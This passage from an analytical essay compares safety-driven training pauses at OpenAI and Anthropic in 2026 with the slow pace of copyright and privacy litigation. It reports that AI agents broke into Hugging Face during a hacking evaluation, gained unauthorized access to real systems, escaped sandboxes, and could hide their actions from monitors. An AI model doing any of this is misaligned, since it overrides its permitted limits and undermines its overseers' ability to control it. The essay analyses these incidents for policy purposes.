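The U.S. Copyright Office's view of fair use and the UK's copyright exception both favor noncommercial research, which gives researchers some legal protection that companies lack. Researchers can also use openly licensed collections, which are too small for training frontier models but large enough for experiments with small ones. For example, testing whether stories about rebellious robots make models less obedient requires only some stories.

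Many safety researchers need access to a company's systems more than they need text. A copyright ruling would not have affected, for example, the 2026 pilot review in which two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

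Inside the companies, safety work competes for computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's agents takes about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. A company with less training text could still run these monitors, but it would have less compute to spare for them if it tried to make up for the missing text with larger models.

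Data limits would probably burden a university lab more than a frontier developer, but they would not affect most of the work that exposed problems in 2026. Barnett's fear of lost alignment data is therefore plausible for research on pretraining, but much less so for research on monitoring and security.

### What interrupted frontier training in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was also finding early signs that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research systems that let them execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

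Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision as possibly the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that promise in February 2026. It still paused some training that summer, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations.

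| Developer | Cause | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flawed environments and accidental training on chain of thought | Changes to the environments used in production | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
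| Anthropic, August | Unauthorized access by Claude models | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |

None of these measures stopped all research. Anthropic's April freeze applied to changes in its training tasks, not to all training. OpenAI later said it had let some work resume under stricter controls during its first pause. Even so, the company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

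The second OpenAI pause, which came less than a month after the company had restarted its largest run, also shows that a delay does not guarantee safety. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own defenses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found previously unknown software flaws and ways for agents to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and communicate with one another. OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training on 1 October. The eleven-day pause addressed a known danger and led to specific repairs, whereas Meta's pause of nearly a year in training on European posts led to clearer notices and an easier way to object.

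No copyright, privacy or labor claim appears to have interrupted a frontier training run in a similar way. The closest cases are the two Irish ones, in which Meta delayed training on European users' public posts and X stopped. Both restrictions lasted much longer than OpenAI's pauses, but each applied to one source of text, and both companies could keep training on the rest. Anthropic kept training after it settled with the book authors.

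The companies also paused reinforcement learning, the kind of training that copyright and privacy claims affect least. A publisher has no obvious right to stop a developer from training a model on hacking tasks that the developer wrote. If a court had ordered OpenAI to remove every novel from its datasets in 2025, the tasks on which its agents learned to attack computers would have remained.

Voluntary pauses are arguably weaker than court orders because companies choose when to end them. Anthropic kept some environments paused until people could review them, and OpenAI waited until it was satisfied with its own repairs, so each developer judged itself. Court orders would be harder to abandon under commercial pressure. This is a good argument for legally binding safety rules, but a weaker one for copyright orders, which a developer can usually end by paying, whether or not its models have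 become safer.

Another reason not to rely only on the companies is that Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, as the company admitted in September. A company can pause only for dangers it notices, so giving outsiders more time to look for others would be valuable. That supports Grace's case for delay, but a smaller supply of text would not by itself give outsiders access to the models.

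### Courts compared with the pace of AI

OpenAI reacted to its September incident within days. Court cases take far longer, and models change a lot in the meantime. The table shows how much the compute used for the largest training runs would grow during each of several proceedings if it kept growing fivefold a year.

| Proceeding | Time | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Irish regulator and X, from court application to agreement | About 1 month | 1.1-fold |
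| Authors and Anthropic, from suit to fair use ruling | 10 months | About 4-fold |
| Authors and Anthropic, from suit to final settlement approval | 23 months | About 22-fold |
| Music publishers and Anthropic, from first suit to fair use hearing | About 3 years | About 125-fold |
| Thomson Reuters and ROSS, from suit to appeal ruling | About 6 years | More than 15,000-fold |

Compute is only a rough guide to capability, and the longest case partly reflects the history of one dispute. OpenAI's risk thresholds allow a more direct comparison. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as having "High" hacking capability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the next threshold, "Critical", which covers models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks without a person guiding each step. The seven months between the two were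 shorter than the ten months that the book authors waited for a fair use ruling, which was quick for these cases.

A slow ruling can still restrain later models. If Judge Stein rejects OpenAI's fair use defense, the decision will affect OpenAI's use of text for its next models, even though the newspapers sued over much older models. Developers may also become cautious before a ruling. An early injunction would be faster, but the music publishers failed to get one.

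The slowness of courts also weakens Barnett's exception for short timelines. He thought badly aimed rules might be worth supporting if very powerful AI was less than five years away. A new lawsuit could easily take most of that time to reach a binding appeal ruling, so it would do little for someone who expects such AI within two or three years. If such AI is much further away, a lawsuit has time to succeed, but governments also have time to adopt rules that address the danger directly. Cases close to a decision, such as the one against OpenAI, are the most likely to matter on a short timeline, and those claimants sued without help from people worried about catastrophe.
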